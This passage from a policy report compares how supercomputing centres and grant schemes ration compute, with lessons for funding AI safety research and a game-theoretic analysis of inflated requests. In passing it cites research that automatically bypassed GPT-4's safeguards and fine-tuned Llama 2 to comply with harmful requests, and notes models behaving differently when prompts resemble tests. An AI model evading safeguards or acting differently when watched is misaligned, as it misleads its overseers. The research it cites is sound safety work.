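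INCITE seems to ration compute mainly by rejecting proposals rather than shrinking them. Applicants asked for about 1 million node-hours on average, and the successful ones received about 920,000. If the winners asked for about as much as other applicants, the committee cut their requests by only about 8 percent on average. Rejected teams can appeal only over errors in the process, such as clerical mistakes, and not over the scientific merit of their proposals.

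### XSEDE and reviewers who don't know the supply

XSEDE, which until 2022 allocated time on academic supercomputers funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), cut awards much more freely. In its reviewer manual, XSEDE (2019) told reviewers to recommend what each project deserved, regardless of how much compute was available. Reviewers learned the total demand only after they had finished their individual reviews.

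If a project already had a peer-reviewed grant, as was usual, the reviewers accepted its scientific merit and assessed its method, its research plan and how efficiently it would use the machine. They reviewed the science only if the project had no such grant. They could reject a proposal outright if it lacked data on the code's performance or didn't mention what other computers the team could use.

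XSEDE received 200 to 250 large requests every quarter. Staff first looked for ineligible applicants and requests in the wrong units, and advised people with huge, poorly justified requests to withdraw (XSEDE, 2019). Staff experts reviewed the smallest of the remaining requests. The others went to a panel meeting that ran from Sunday evening to late Monday afternoon.

On the Sunday, the reviewers of each proposal met for five or ten minutes to settle their differences. The whole committee discussed the largest requests the next morning, then split into groups by field. Anyone with a conflict of interest had to leave the room. At the end of each session, members could reopen an earlier case if they thought they had judged later ones more harshly or more leniently.

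After the reviewers left, XSEDE's staff and the people who ran the machines fitted the recommended awards to the available computing time, a step they called reconciliation. They moved some projects to machines with less demand, then used a formula to reduce the other awards, giving priority to NSF-funded projects. The panel could ask them to spare a project if its recommended award was so small that any cut would make the work impossible.

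XSEDE also reported to the NSF the total compute that reviewers recommended, as a measure of how much researchers needed. Executives at an AI company could use a similar figure to decide how much compute to set aside for safety research. If reviewers recommended 4 million GPU-hours and safety teams had only 2 million, the executives would know roughly how much good work they were turning down. But the figure would probably be too high, because reviewers who don't have to stay within a budget have little reason to be strict.

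XSEDE's successor, ACCESS, gives researchers credits that they can exchange for time on different machines. ACCESS sets the exchange rates from benchmarks of the machines' performance, according to *FAIR-Compute*, a report on sharing research computers in the UK (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026). Under XSEDE, a machine's operators had to approve each transfer to it. Credits make it easier to switch between similar machines, but they help less with frontier safety research, because a team that needs a company's unreleased checkpoint can't use its credits elsewhere.

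### Two separate judgments at DiRAC

DiRAC, the UK's computing service for theoretical physics and cosmology, reviews a proposal's scientific merit and its computing needs independently. Zachariadis and colleagues call this "double jeopardy" because a proposal can fail on either count. If each review wrongly rejected one good proposal in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would reject almost one good proposal in five.

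When the science and the compute request are reviewed separately, an exciting idea cannot make up for a wasteful request, and computing experts don't have to decide whether the physics is interesting. XSEDE avoided much of the duplicated work by relying on reviews that funders had already done. A safety team at an AI company usually has no outside grant, so someone has to judge its research question as well as its compute request.

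### How Canada turns a score into an award

At the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which coordinates the country's academic computing, volunteer experts score each new proposal out of 5 and staff check its technical needs. For time on ordinary processors (CPUs), the Alliance then calculates the award with a formula based on the score and the size of the request. It measures this time in core-years. One core-year is one processor core used for a year.

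*2022 CPU Scaling Functions* (2022) explains how the Alliance cut requests in the 2021 round. The first cut depended on score. If a project scored higher than 70 percent of the others, it kept about 70 percent of its request. The Alliance then made a further cut in brackets, like income tax. A project kept the first 100 core-years in full, lost 24 percent of the next 900, and lost 38 percent of anything above 1,000.

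Suppose such a project asks for 2,000 core-years. Its score brings this down to 1,400, and the second cut leaves:

100 + (0.76 × 900) + (0.62 × 400) = 1,032 core-years

The project gets just over half of what it asked for. Suppose a weaker project asks for 300 core-years and scores higher than only 10 percent of the others. Its score would leave it with 30 core-years, but the formula gives at least 50 to any project that scores 3.0 or higher, so it gets 50. Projects that score below 3.0 get nothing.

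The 2021 awards fit this simple version quite well for high scores. One project that scored 4.8 asked for 230 core-years and received 199. Its score evidently did not reduce its award, so it received the first 100 in full and 76 percent of the other 130. Two projects that scored 3.0 asked for 309 and 1,900 core-years and received 115 and 230. The simple version does not reproduce all of these awards, because the Alliance could adjust the effect of the scores and considered a bonus for small, low-scoring requests.

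The formula is more predictable than a committee and favours small requests, but it does not identify which experiment a team should drop. A project that needs 2,000 core-years for a single run may get little use out of 1,032. Applicants also have a reason to inflate their requests, because at any given score a larger request gets a larger award.

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) received 702 applications for its 2025 round and met 84 percent of the demand for CPUs. New machines had raised capacity to about 700,000 core-years, well above the 491,000 requested. The Alliance still scaled down requests, though less severely than before, and lowered the minimum score to 2.1.

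The Alliance met only 31 percent of the demand for GPUs, up from 21 percent in 2024. It measures GPU time in units that give faster chips more weight. Researchers requested 43,862 units, about 2.25 times the 19,475 that the machines could supply, but the Alliance awarded only 13,673, or 70 percent of the supply. It says that most applicants overestimate their GPU needs and then leave part of their award unused, which may be one reason it did not award the full supply. Researchers without an award can also use spare capacity.

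The Alliance divides GPUs by score, but it also considers the technical case, field of research, group size and applicants' past GPU use. Most safety experiments need GPUs, so the Canadian system would give safety researchers less certainty than its CPU formula suggests. The emphasis on past use could also disadvantage a new safety team.

### What review costs

UK operators told Zachariadis and colleagues that reviews took 60 to 100 person-hours. DiRAC assessed roughly 67 applications per round. Zachariadis and colleagues argue that manual review limits the growth of these services more than hardware does. If 60 to 100 hours covered a whole round at DiRAC, each application would get about 55 to 90 minutes. That seems very little for two separate reviews, so the figure may leave out some of the reviewers' work.

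According to XSEDE's records, each panel meeting cost about $37,600, mostly for flights, hotel rooms and food, which came to about $150,000 a year. XSEDE also paid for the equivalent of 2.6 full-time staff to run the process. The 40 to 50 reviewers who attended were volunteers, and most had up to nine proposals each. If 45 reviewers spent two hours on each of eight proposals and then ten hours in the meeting, they would have spent 1,170 hours in total, or about seven hours for each of the roughly 160 proposals discussed. The two hours per proposal is a guess, and the total excludes the time applicants spent writing.

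Berrill and colleagues value an average INCITE award at several million dollars, so even 100 hours of review would add little to its cost. But it makes no sense to assemble a panel for a project small enough to run on rented chips.

Centres therefore set a minimum size for full review. Canada raised its minimum in 2024 to 200 core-years of CPU time or 25 units of GPU time, partly to reduce the number of applications. By the Alliance's estimate of its costs, the CPU minimum is worth about 22,000 Canadian dollars and the GPU minimum about 29,000. Researchers who need less can use a simpler service without entering the competition. The change had only a modest effect. Applications fell by 37 in 2024, then rose by 32 the next year.

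### Which steps suit safety research

An AI company could adopt the technical check almost unchanged. Its engineers can tell whether a safety team's code is efficient and its estimate of GPU-hours is sound without judging the research question. Milestones would also be useful, since managers could use them to see what a team would be unable to finish if its compute were cut.

INCITE's early-career track is a good model for combining review with a set-aside. INCITE reserves 10 percent of its computing time for researchers who are less than ten years past their doctorate and have never led an INCITE project. Reviewers judge their proposals by the same standard as everyone else's, and the awards committee then considers the good ones separately. In the 2026 round, these researchers received 16 percent of the time. A company could likewise reserve compute for safety projects, so that they don't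 compete with work on its next product, and still reject weak proposals.

A detailed forecast is harder to demand. A safety researcher who finds that a model behaves differently when a prompt resembles a test may need a completely different set of experiments the next week. Even Canada's applicants, many of whom run well-established programs, struggle to estimate their GPU needs. XSEDE sometimes accepted an estimate based on early experience in place of a full list of runs. A company could give a team a small award first and decide on the rest once the team has results, but it would have to reserve compute for the later awards. XSEDE often had none left for projects that needed more.

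The annual cycle is also too slow for some safety work. Applicants for Canada's 2026 awards had to submit by 4 November 2025 and could start in early April, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide* and *RAC Fast Track Application Guide*. XSEDE's quarterly cycle took about two and a half months from deadline to start. On either schedule, a team that applied when Anthropic finished a new frontier model could start only after the 14-day waiting period had ended.

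Even the faster routes may be too slow. XSEDE aimed to decide on small startup requests within ten business days, which would use up Anthropic's entire waiting period. But it also let applicants ask for an advance of up to 10 percent of a large request before the award period began. An AI company could go further and let one person approve small, urgent safety projects the same day, then review them afterwards. It could also approve some projects before a model is ready, since much of the testing is predictable.

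A safety proposal may describe an unreleased model or a way around its safeguards, so the team may not want many people to read it. INCITE tells applicants to leave proprietary information out of their proposals, though they may use proprietary data in their research. Its computing centres also prohibit information about the development of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons on their machines, which could rule out some tests of whether a model can help people build such weapons.

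Canada makes its reviewers sign non-disclosure agreements, and an AI company could do the same with outside experts. Using only its own staff would make secrets easier to keep but independent reviewers harder to find. XSEDE treated employment at the applicant's institution as a conflict of interest, and under that rule nobody at the company could review a colleague's proposal. As a compromise, staff with access to the model could do the technical check, and outside reviewers could read a version of the proposal without the dangerous details. The outside reviewers could then judge whether the question is important, but they would have to trust the staff on whether the experiment can answer it.

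## Programmes that give compute to outside safety researchers

Governments, charities and companies run a handful of schemes that give compute, or money to buy it, to safety researchers outside AI companies. Most require much less paperwork than INCITE. Several had closed by late 2026, and some have published almost nothing about how they choose recipients.

### Grants with compute attached

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with money from other governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and later OpenAI. Universities, non-profits, companies and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The institute could add credits for cloud computing or for querying a company's models. CIFAR, a Canadian research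 organisation that helped fund the project, told prospective applicants that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was offering up to £5 million of the cloud credits.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited the first application to 500 words for the problem, 500 for the planned results and 200 for the budget. Reviewers judged whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it with the resources requested. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from an adviser, according to the institute's *How to apply*. A panel that did not include these advisers assessed the full proposals, and each funder could also score them by its own criteria.

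The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. At most 7.5 percent of applicants succeeded, compared with 46 percent of new proposals at INCITE. Reviewers made about 94 percent of the rejections from the first form alone, so for roughly seven in eight applicants they saw no more than 200 words on the budget, including any compute.

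For many of these projects, 200 words were probably enough to justify the request for compute. One winning team, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, studies the rules and incentives that surround AI systems, and that work shouldn't need many GPUs. Another, at Stanford, wants to test a new method of training models at a meaningful scale, and 200 words leave little room to justify that request.

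The institute planned to decide by 19 November 2025, ten weeks after the deadline. The government announced the winners on 20 February 2026 and said that a second round would open that summer, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, the institute had closed applications and written that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It expects to offer other academic grants. The institute's earlier Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project and added compute case by case, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

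The AI Safety Fund gives money for research on frontier models and for independent tests of them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support it together with several charities, and it has raised more than $10 million. In its second round, in 2025, it picked 11 projects from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum, an industry association founded by the same four companies, describes the review as rigorous but names neither the reviewers nor the criteria.

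Most of the winning projects test or monitor finished models. SecureBio, for example, examines whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. A project like this needs access to good models more than chips. The fund's last call for proposals closed in January 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, and the Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow, urgent projects.

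### Chips and credits from donors

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, gives researchers time on its own cluster instead of money. Its staff approve every project in advance. They exclude work that improves a model's general capabilities, such as its reasoning on ordinary tasks, and work that makes a model safer only by making it more capable. Anyone who uses the cluster for something outside the approved project faces suspension.

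This rule is close to Dean and Larsen's strict definition of capabilities work and has the same drawback, but it is much easier to enforce because CAIS staff read about each project before its first job starts.

An approved team may use as many GPU-hours as it can get. The scheduling software gives low priority to jobs that need many GPUs, and stops every job after 48 hours unless staff have agreed to a longer one. The Center for AI Safety reported that the cluster had 256 A100s, an older and slower chip than the H100. Even a job that used the whole cluster for 48 hours would get about 12,300 GPU-hours, well short of the 20,000 that one of Tice's runs used. The team could save its model and resume the run later, but would have to queue again.

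The cluster therefore suits many small experiments, some of which have been important. One project that CAIS lists developed an attack that automatically got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4. Another showed that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning could make Meta's Llama 2 comply with almost any harmful request.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) asks each team for an update three times a year, after the deadlines of the big machine learning conferences. When a team's access runs out, staff review its past results and new proposal before extending access. By September 2025, CAIS was accepting new outside applicants only if they already had an AI safety grant from the charity Schmidt Sciences, whose reviewers therefore in effect screened new applicants first. The general application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was meant mainly for professors and is closed. CAIS gives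 no success rate.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published the weights of its Inkling models in 2026. That August it offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Applicants sent a one-page summary and their CVs by 25 September, and the company promised to review them within a week.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants* sets out four criteria: relevance to model safety, feasibility, how simple and general the method is, and, for tests, whether they measure what they claim to. Winners get up to six months of access and support. The company has not published who reviewed the proposals or how many were accepted.

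In October 2026, Nvidia promised $50 million worth of compute a year for five years, far more than any of these schemes provides, for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Most of it is for the wider UK safety and security research community, and the rest will go to Imperial College London and two new labs, BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London. Nvidia will pay British cloud companies to supply the compute, but it has yet to choose them or agree the terms. It hasn't said who will judge requests, by what criteria or how quickly, and there is no success rate because there has been no competition.

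Nvidia also hasn't distinguished safety research from capabilities research the way CAIS has. It says the compute is only for safety and security, but BOLD develops AI systems that learn and adapt, and SOFAIR explores new open-source designs for AI systems. CAIS would probably reject some of that work. Without a published definition, outsiders can't tell how much of the $50 million will go to safety research in CAIS's sense.

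By late 2026, the calls from the Alignment Project, the AI Safety Fund and Thinking Machines had all closed. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, offered grants, office space and compute at its hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, but its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* listed a deadline of 31 October. A researcher without a Schmidt Sciences grant was left mainly with the public machines.

### Public machines

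In the United States, the public route to compute is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The NSF began it as a pilot in January 2024, with machines from government centres and donations from companies. According to the NAIRR Pilot, researchers and educators based in the US can apply at any time with a proposal of under three pages, and other scientists review proposals about once a month. Awards usually last twelve months.

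Researchers who want to test their code first can request up to three months of access and get an answer in about two weeks, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*. The guide also lists credits for querying OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so researchers can get company credits through NAIRR when the companies' own calls are closed.

In its first call, *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*, the NAIRR Pilot asked especially for projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including ways to test and verify AI systems. By May 2024, safety was listed alongside areas such as cancer treatment, farming and manufacturing, according to the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024). Bruch's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026) reported that NAIRR's goals still included interpretability (working out what happens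 inside a model), security and trust. These goals apply to the whole programme and don't reserve any compute for safety projects.

NAIRR had connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources by September 2026. Companies were giving it about $80 million a year in kind, according to UIDP, an association of universities and companies. If they gave that much throughout the programme's two and a half years, each recipient got an average of about $220,000 worth. That figure is very rough, since it includes data and software as well as compute, and the companies may have valued their donations at list prices. The NSF reports how many projects it has supported but not how many it turned down.

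In September 2026, the NSF set up a centre to run NAIRR, with $35 million over five years. But NAIRR still had no permanent legal status. Earlier that year, a group of senators had reintroduced a bill to grant it that status, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

The UK's equivalent is the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. The *AI open access call* (2026) offered researchers and developers in the UK between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours each, from a pool of 8 million. The pool was large enough for only five awards of the maximum size.

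Each applicant had to review up to five other applicants' proposals, and anyone who missed the deadline lost their own place in the competition. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, divided the reviewers into groups so that nobody's scores could affect their own ranking. It then sorted the proposals into three tiers and allocated hours to the top tier first, drawing lots where necessary. Any remaining hours could go to the middle tier by the same method, known as a partial lottery. Officials made the final decision and kept the right to interrupt any project for urgent national needs.

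The reviewers scored how well each proposal matched six priority areas, such as fusion energy and medical research, and AI safety was not one of them. A safety team could have argued that its work counted as "AI for scientific discovery", which includes new algorithms and software, but it would have competed with teams that fitted the call much better. An earlier AIRR call, the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers*, used an independent panel of AI researchers and had no safety area either.

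The open access call closed in July 2026, but AIRR's smaller Gateway route was still open in the autumn. It offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, and its scope includes work on algorithms that resist attack. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, staff review the proposals and aim to make awards every two weeks, so a successful team can start about a month after applying. They look for a new use of AI, a clear benefit and a link to government policy.

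If there isn't enough compute for all the good proposals, Gateway uses a partial lottery too, with priority for people who have never used AIRR. The open access call instead asked for evidence of previous GPU use. A new safety team would do well to start with Gateway, use the results to show that it needs more compute, and then apply for a larger call if one covers its subject. UKRI gives no success rate for either route.

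### What an award can pay for

Nvidia's and Thinking Machines' awards are in dollars, so I converted them into GPU-hours to compare them with the others. EconoTimes reported October 2026 prices of $2.74 to $3.53 an hour for an H100. At those prices, $50,000 buys between 14,000 and 18,000 H100-hours, and Nvidia's $50 million a year buys between 14 million and 18 million. The real amounts could be quite different, because Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning rather than chips by the hour, and nobody knows what Nvidia's suppliers will charge.

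For comparison, a frontier cluster of 200,000 chips can supply about 1.75 billion GPU-hours a year. The last column shows how long such a cluster would take to supply each amount. These times are calculated as if all chips were equally fast, so only their order of magnitude is meaningful.

| Compute | GPU-hours | Time on 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| AIRR Gateway, one award | 10,000 | 3 minutes |
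| Thinking Machines, largest award | 14,000–18,000 | 4–5 minutes |
| A small cluster of 80 chips, one year | 700,000 | 3.5 hours |
| AIRR open access, largest award | 1.4 million | 7 hours |
| CAIS cluster of 256 chips, one year | 2.2 million | 11 hours |
| AIRR open access, entire pool | 8 million | 40 hours |
| Nvidia's pledge, one year | 14–18 million | 3–4 days |
| Retraining the last tenth of a model like Grok 4 | 25 million | 5 days |

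A Gateway award would provide enough compute for about ten projects the size of *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, which fine-tuned existing models. The same award would cover only half of one of Tice's training runs, or three-quarters with the extra 50 percent that a team can request after using most of its award.

The largest Thinking Machines award is worth slightly less than one of Tice's runs. But Tinker is for fine-tuning, so the team couldn't use it to change a model's pretraining. The team could fine-tune an open model to be better at defending computers and check whether it had also become better at attacking them, one of the experiments the company suggests. It could also study whether a model's safety training survives further fine-tuning, the question that *Beyond Safe Data* raised.

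If AWS's £5 million in credits had been divided equally among the Alignment Project's 60 winners, each would have received about £83,000. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, that would buy 31,000 to 40,000 H100-hours, enough for one or two runs like Tice's. A team could get much more credit if other teams needed none, or it could spend part of its grant on compute. But even a whole £1 million grant would buy less than 500,000 hours at the same prices, far too few for the retraining experiment.

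The largest open access award is enough for 70 of Tice's runs, or for one much larger model. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so if a team increases both equally, 70 times the compute can train a model about eight times as large as Tice's, with about 58 billion parameters instead of 6.9 billion. The team could instead train models of several sizes, up to perhaps 40 billion parameters, and see whether the benefit of the altered text shrinks as models grow. That would be the best evidence on this question that an outside team could get from any of these schemes, provided the reviewers accepted the project as AI for science.

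Query credits are the only award that gives outsiders access to the best closed models. They suit studies of how a finished model behaves, such as whether it deceives users or helps with a cyberattack, but not studies of which part of its training caused that behaviour.

### How close this comes to frontier compute

These schemes mostly provide smaller amounts of compute and access to finished models. Isambard-AI is probably the closest thing to a frontier cluster that outside safety researchers can apply to use. The retraining experiment's 25 million GPU-hours would take the whole cluster more than six months. The largest award available on it in 2026 was about 6 percent of those GPU-hours.

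Nvidia's pledge could change this, depending on how it is divided. Split equally among 100 teams, a year's donation would give each 140,000 to 180,000 H100-hours, enough for seven to nine of Tice's runs. If one team got all of it, that team would have 57 to 73 percent of the compute needed for the retraining experiment. Two years' worth would be enough if Nvidia let the team save it up and a supplier could provide that many chips together. Many small awards seem more likely, and are probably better for most research, but they would leave the largest experiments to the companies.

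Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said in January 2026 that the agency would be "priced out" of the highest end of computing, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. She wants researchers to have broad access one level down, where they can first test new ideas. She also said they must stay within "shooting distance" of the top, or promising ideas cannot move up.

Small awards are a reasonable way to support safety research. The studies of GPT-4 and Llama 2 on CAIS's cluster didn't require training a frontier model, and a small experiment can show that an idea isn't worth a larger one. But when an idea works, a small award may not be enough to take it further. An outside team that finds a better way to pretrain a small model still has to persuade a company to try it on a large one.

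A grant scheme partly funded by AI companies could help with this step, for example by having the companies promise to test the best results on their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI both fund the Alignment Project, but it advertises only money, credits, expert advice and possible investment. NAIRR has "deep partnerships", in which companies work directly with selected research teams on terms that vary by company. Such a partnership could include access to checkpoints if the company were willing.

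## Why applicants ask for more than they need

Over-requesting means knowingly asking for more compute than a project needs, so that more is left after cuts. The formulas that Canada and XSEDE used to scale down awards both created an incentive to do this, because they gave more to applicants who asked for more. That doesn't show that applicants over-requested, and an honest applicant can have good reasons to ask for more than the planned runs would use.

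### Four explanations for one request

Suppose a safety team plans ten training runs, each on 1,000 GPUs for 20 hours. The runs need 200,000 GPU-hours, but the team asks for 300,000.

An applicant may ask for extra compute because it is unsure how much it will need. A team whose last project used far more compute in total than its main experiments required, as *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* did, might raise its estimate by half even if it doesn't expect reviewers to cut the request. An applicant may also declare a reserve, such as a budget line that sets aside 100,000 GPU-hours for failed runs.

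Alternatively, the team may have padded the running time of each job. The scheduler, the program that decides which job runs when, often stops a job that overruns its slot. A cautious team therefore books 30 hours for a 20-hour run, and ten such bookings add up to 300,000 GPU-hours. Finally, the team may be over-requesting, which it is doing only if it asks for 300,000 because it expects managers to cut every request by a third and wants to end up with 200,000.

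The team's later use of the compute doesn't show which explanation is right. If every run succeeds at the first attempt, the team uses 200,000 GPU-hours whatever its motive was. If it receives all 300,000, it may well spend the rest on extra runs it would never have asked for. The explanations differ in how much the team would have requested if it had known it would get the full amount. An unsure or cautious team would still have asked for 300,000, and an over-requesting team for 200,000. Nobody can observe this directly, and a team can have several of these motives at once.

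How much compute a project needs is also clear only once someone has stated the question and how confident they want to be in the answer. Ten runs give a more reliable answer than five, and twenty would be better still.

### What a proportional cut rewards

A proportional cut reduces every request by the same percentage so that the total fits the supply. This rewards teams that inflate their requests, even though it looks fair.

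Say a company has 100 units of compute for three safety teams. The interpretability team needs 20, the testing team 35 and the training team 65, or 120 in total. If all three ask for what they need, the company cuts each request by a sixth, and they receive 16.7, 29.2 and 54.2 units.

The interpretability team can do better by asking for 25. Total requests are then 125, everyone receives 80 percent, and the team gets exactly the 20 it needs. The other teams pay for this, as the testing team drops to 28 and the training team to 52. In general, a team that needs *n* units out of a supply of *S*, when the others ask for *R* between them, gets its full need by requesting

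n × R / (S − n)

For the interpretability team, this is 20 × 100 / 80 = 25.

The other teams can make the same calculation. The testing team now has to ask for 48.5 units to get the 35 it needs, and the training team would then have to ask for 136 to get its 65. Suppose the company accepts no request above 100, its entire supply. The training team asks for 100, and the interpretability team's request for 25 now gets it only 14.4, less than it got when everyone was honest. So it raises its request again, and so does the testing team. They settle at requests of 44.4, 77.8 and 100, with awards of 20, 35 and 45. No team can then gain by changing only its own request, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The company receives requests for 222 units, although the teams need only 120.

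Without the upper limit, the teams' requests would never settle. Their needs add up to 120 and their awards to 100, so at least one team is always short and can get more by asking for more. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) finds the same problem in a model of retailers who order from a supplier. When the supplier cuts orders proportionally, there may be no equilibrium, and then a retailer can justify any order above its real need. As a result, a retailer with a high need may end up with less than one with a low need.

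In the three-team example, the limit affects only how inflated the requests become. If the company accepted requests of up to 200, every request would double and stated demand would reach 444, but the awards would still be 20, 35 and 45. The training team would get 45 even if it went back to asking for 65, because the smaller teams would still pad their requests enough to cover their needs. (The uniform rule would produce the same awards from honest requests, with a ceiling of 45.)

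A technical check changes the result. Suppose the company's engineers can spot padding only when it exceeds a quarter. All three teams then pad by a quarter, and because they all pad equally, they receive what honest requests would have brought them. Padding no longer distorts the awards, but it still raises measured demand to 150, a quarter more than the teams need.

| What the teams do | Requests | Awards | Stated demand |
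|---|---|---|---|
| All ask for what they need | 20, 35, 65 | 16.7, 29.2, 54.2 | 120 |
| Only the interpretability team pads | 25, 35, 65 | 20, 28, 52 | 125 |
| All pad by a quarter, the most that engineers miss | 25, 43.8, 81.3 | 16.7, 29.2, 54.2 | 150 |
| All respond to each other, up to 100 each | 44.4, 77.8, 100 | 20, 35, 45 | 222 |
| As above, but teams also want surplus compute | 100, 100, 100 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 300 |

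Every row but the last is based on the assumption that surplus compute is worthless to a team, so the interpretability team stops at 20 even if it could get 30. Without this assumption, every team asks for the maximum and gets a third of the supply. The interpretability team then has 13.3 units more than it needs, while the training team has about half of what it needs. A real team probably falls in between, because it can nearly always think of another experiment, but that experiment is usually worth less than the ones it planned.

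The example also assumes that the teams know each other's needs. Real applicants don't, but they know how much their last request was cut. Chen, Poon and colleagues (2016), in *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing*, interviewed people who worked with the supercomputers at NERSC, a US Department of Energy centre. One scientist's project had asked for 62 million hours and received 50 million. "We should have asked for 75 million hours," the scientist said, because the project really needed 62 million. This is almost exactly the calculation above, since the project got 81 percent of its request and 81 percent of 75 million is about 60 million.

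The scientist regretted making an honest request, but the remark doesn't show that they inflated the next one. Another scientist in the study asked for 15 million hours, received 12 million, and had 15 million by the end of the year because NERSC kept topping up the award. A scientist with that experience has less reason to pad a request. Chen and colleagues interviewed 15 people, and only four of them were scientists who used the machines for their own research, so the study can't show how common either attitude was.

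### Shortage gaming in supply chains

The theory of over-requesting comes from research on how shops order goods. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) gives four explanations for the bullwhip effect, in which shops' orders to manufacturers swing more widely than their sales to customers. One is the "rationing game", or shortage gaming, in which shops order more than they want when they expect a shortage.

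Lee and colleagues modeled several identical retailers that order from one manufacturer before they know how many customers will come or how much the manufacturer will produce. Each missed sale costs a retailer *p*, and each unsold item costs *h*. If supply is unlimited, a retailer should order enough to have a *p* / (*p* + *h*) chance of meeting demand. That chance is 75 percent when a missed sale costs three times as much as an unsold item. Lee and colleagues proved that if the manufacturer can run short and divides its output in proportion to orders, retailers order at least as much as they would with unlimited supply, and strictly more under mild conditions.

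In this model, the amount a team would order under unlimited supply already includes a sensible reserve, so only the excess above that amount counts as over-requesting in response to rationing. The model also suggests that honest requests for compute will be large. Unused GPU-hours often cost a research team nothing, which makes *h* close to zero, so even a team certain of getting its full request would ask for enough to cover nearly the worst case.

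Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang gave real examples in a companion article for managers, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*. When Hewlett-Packard couldn't make enough LaserJet III printers and rationed them, orders surged, and its managers couldn't tell how many were genuine. Once the rationing ended, many resellers cancelled their orders. Excess stock and unnecessary new capacity cost the company millions of dollars. Motorola ran short of mobile phones at Christmas in 1992 and 1993, so distributors ordered far too many towards the end of 1994. Motorola reported record earnings, but its share price fell by almost 10 percent when investors realised that the phones were sitting in warehouses.

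Researchers who apply to several compute schemes for one project act much like buyers of memory chips in the 1980s, who placed the same order with several suppliers, took the first delivery and cancelled the rest. Even if none of their requests is inflated, adding up demand across the schemes will count the project several times.

These cases may have been picked for their drama. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* provides more systematic evidence, from a supply chain of 73 stores with 3,251 products over 1,370 days. When the supplier ran low, stores rushed to stockpile. By the study's estimates, these runs increased measures of the bullwhip effect by 6 to 19 percent, so shortage gaming accounted for a fairly small part of the swings in orders.

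Two differences make the comparison with compute uncertain. Retailers pay for what they receive, while researchers usually get compute free, which should make researchers more willing to inflate their requests. But researchers, unlike retailers, have to justify their requests in 15 pages and persuade reviewers and engineers that their figures make sense, which should discourage inflation.

Lee and colleagues argue that exaggeration grows at each layer of a supply chain. The same could happen inside a company. If a researcher adds 25 percent when asking a team leader for compute, and the team leader and the head of safety each add another 25 percent when passing the request up, the executives receive a request for almost twice the real need, though each person may think of the extra as a modest precaution.

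### Requests and awards on US academic machines

The longest record of requests and awards in this literature comes from XSEDE, which allocated time on US academic supercomputers. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018) found that XSEDE awarded more than 40 percent of the compute requested in 2011 and between 20 and 30 percent in 2017. Requests grew almost every year, while the number of processor cores stayed about the same and total computing power rose only moderately.

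One would expect this pattern if applicants had learned to inflate their requests. A project that needs 1 million hours and expects to receive a quarter of its request has to ask for 4 million. If many projects do this, the share of requested hours that gets granted falls again, and next year's applicants have to ask for even more.

But growing demand would produce the same pattern. Between 2011 and 2017, the number of lead researchers who used the machines rose by 40 percent, the number of users by 93 percent and the number of institutions by 80 percent. For awards to fall from 45 to 25 percent of requests, for example, the ratio of requests to awards has to rise by a factor of 1.8. The growth in users could account for much of that, especially if established groups also moved on to larger simulations. XSEDE's reviewers also reduced some requests on their merits before the staff made any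 cuts for lack of supply, so a stricter panel would lower the percentage even if demand and applicants' honesty stayed the same.

Projects used about 89 percent of the compute awarded between July 2011 and December 2016, but this is very weak evidence that applicants asked only for what they needed, because deep cuts to requests leave few teams with a surplus. A team that needs 50 units, asks for 100 and receives 25 will use all 25, even though it requested twice what it needed.

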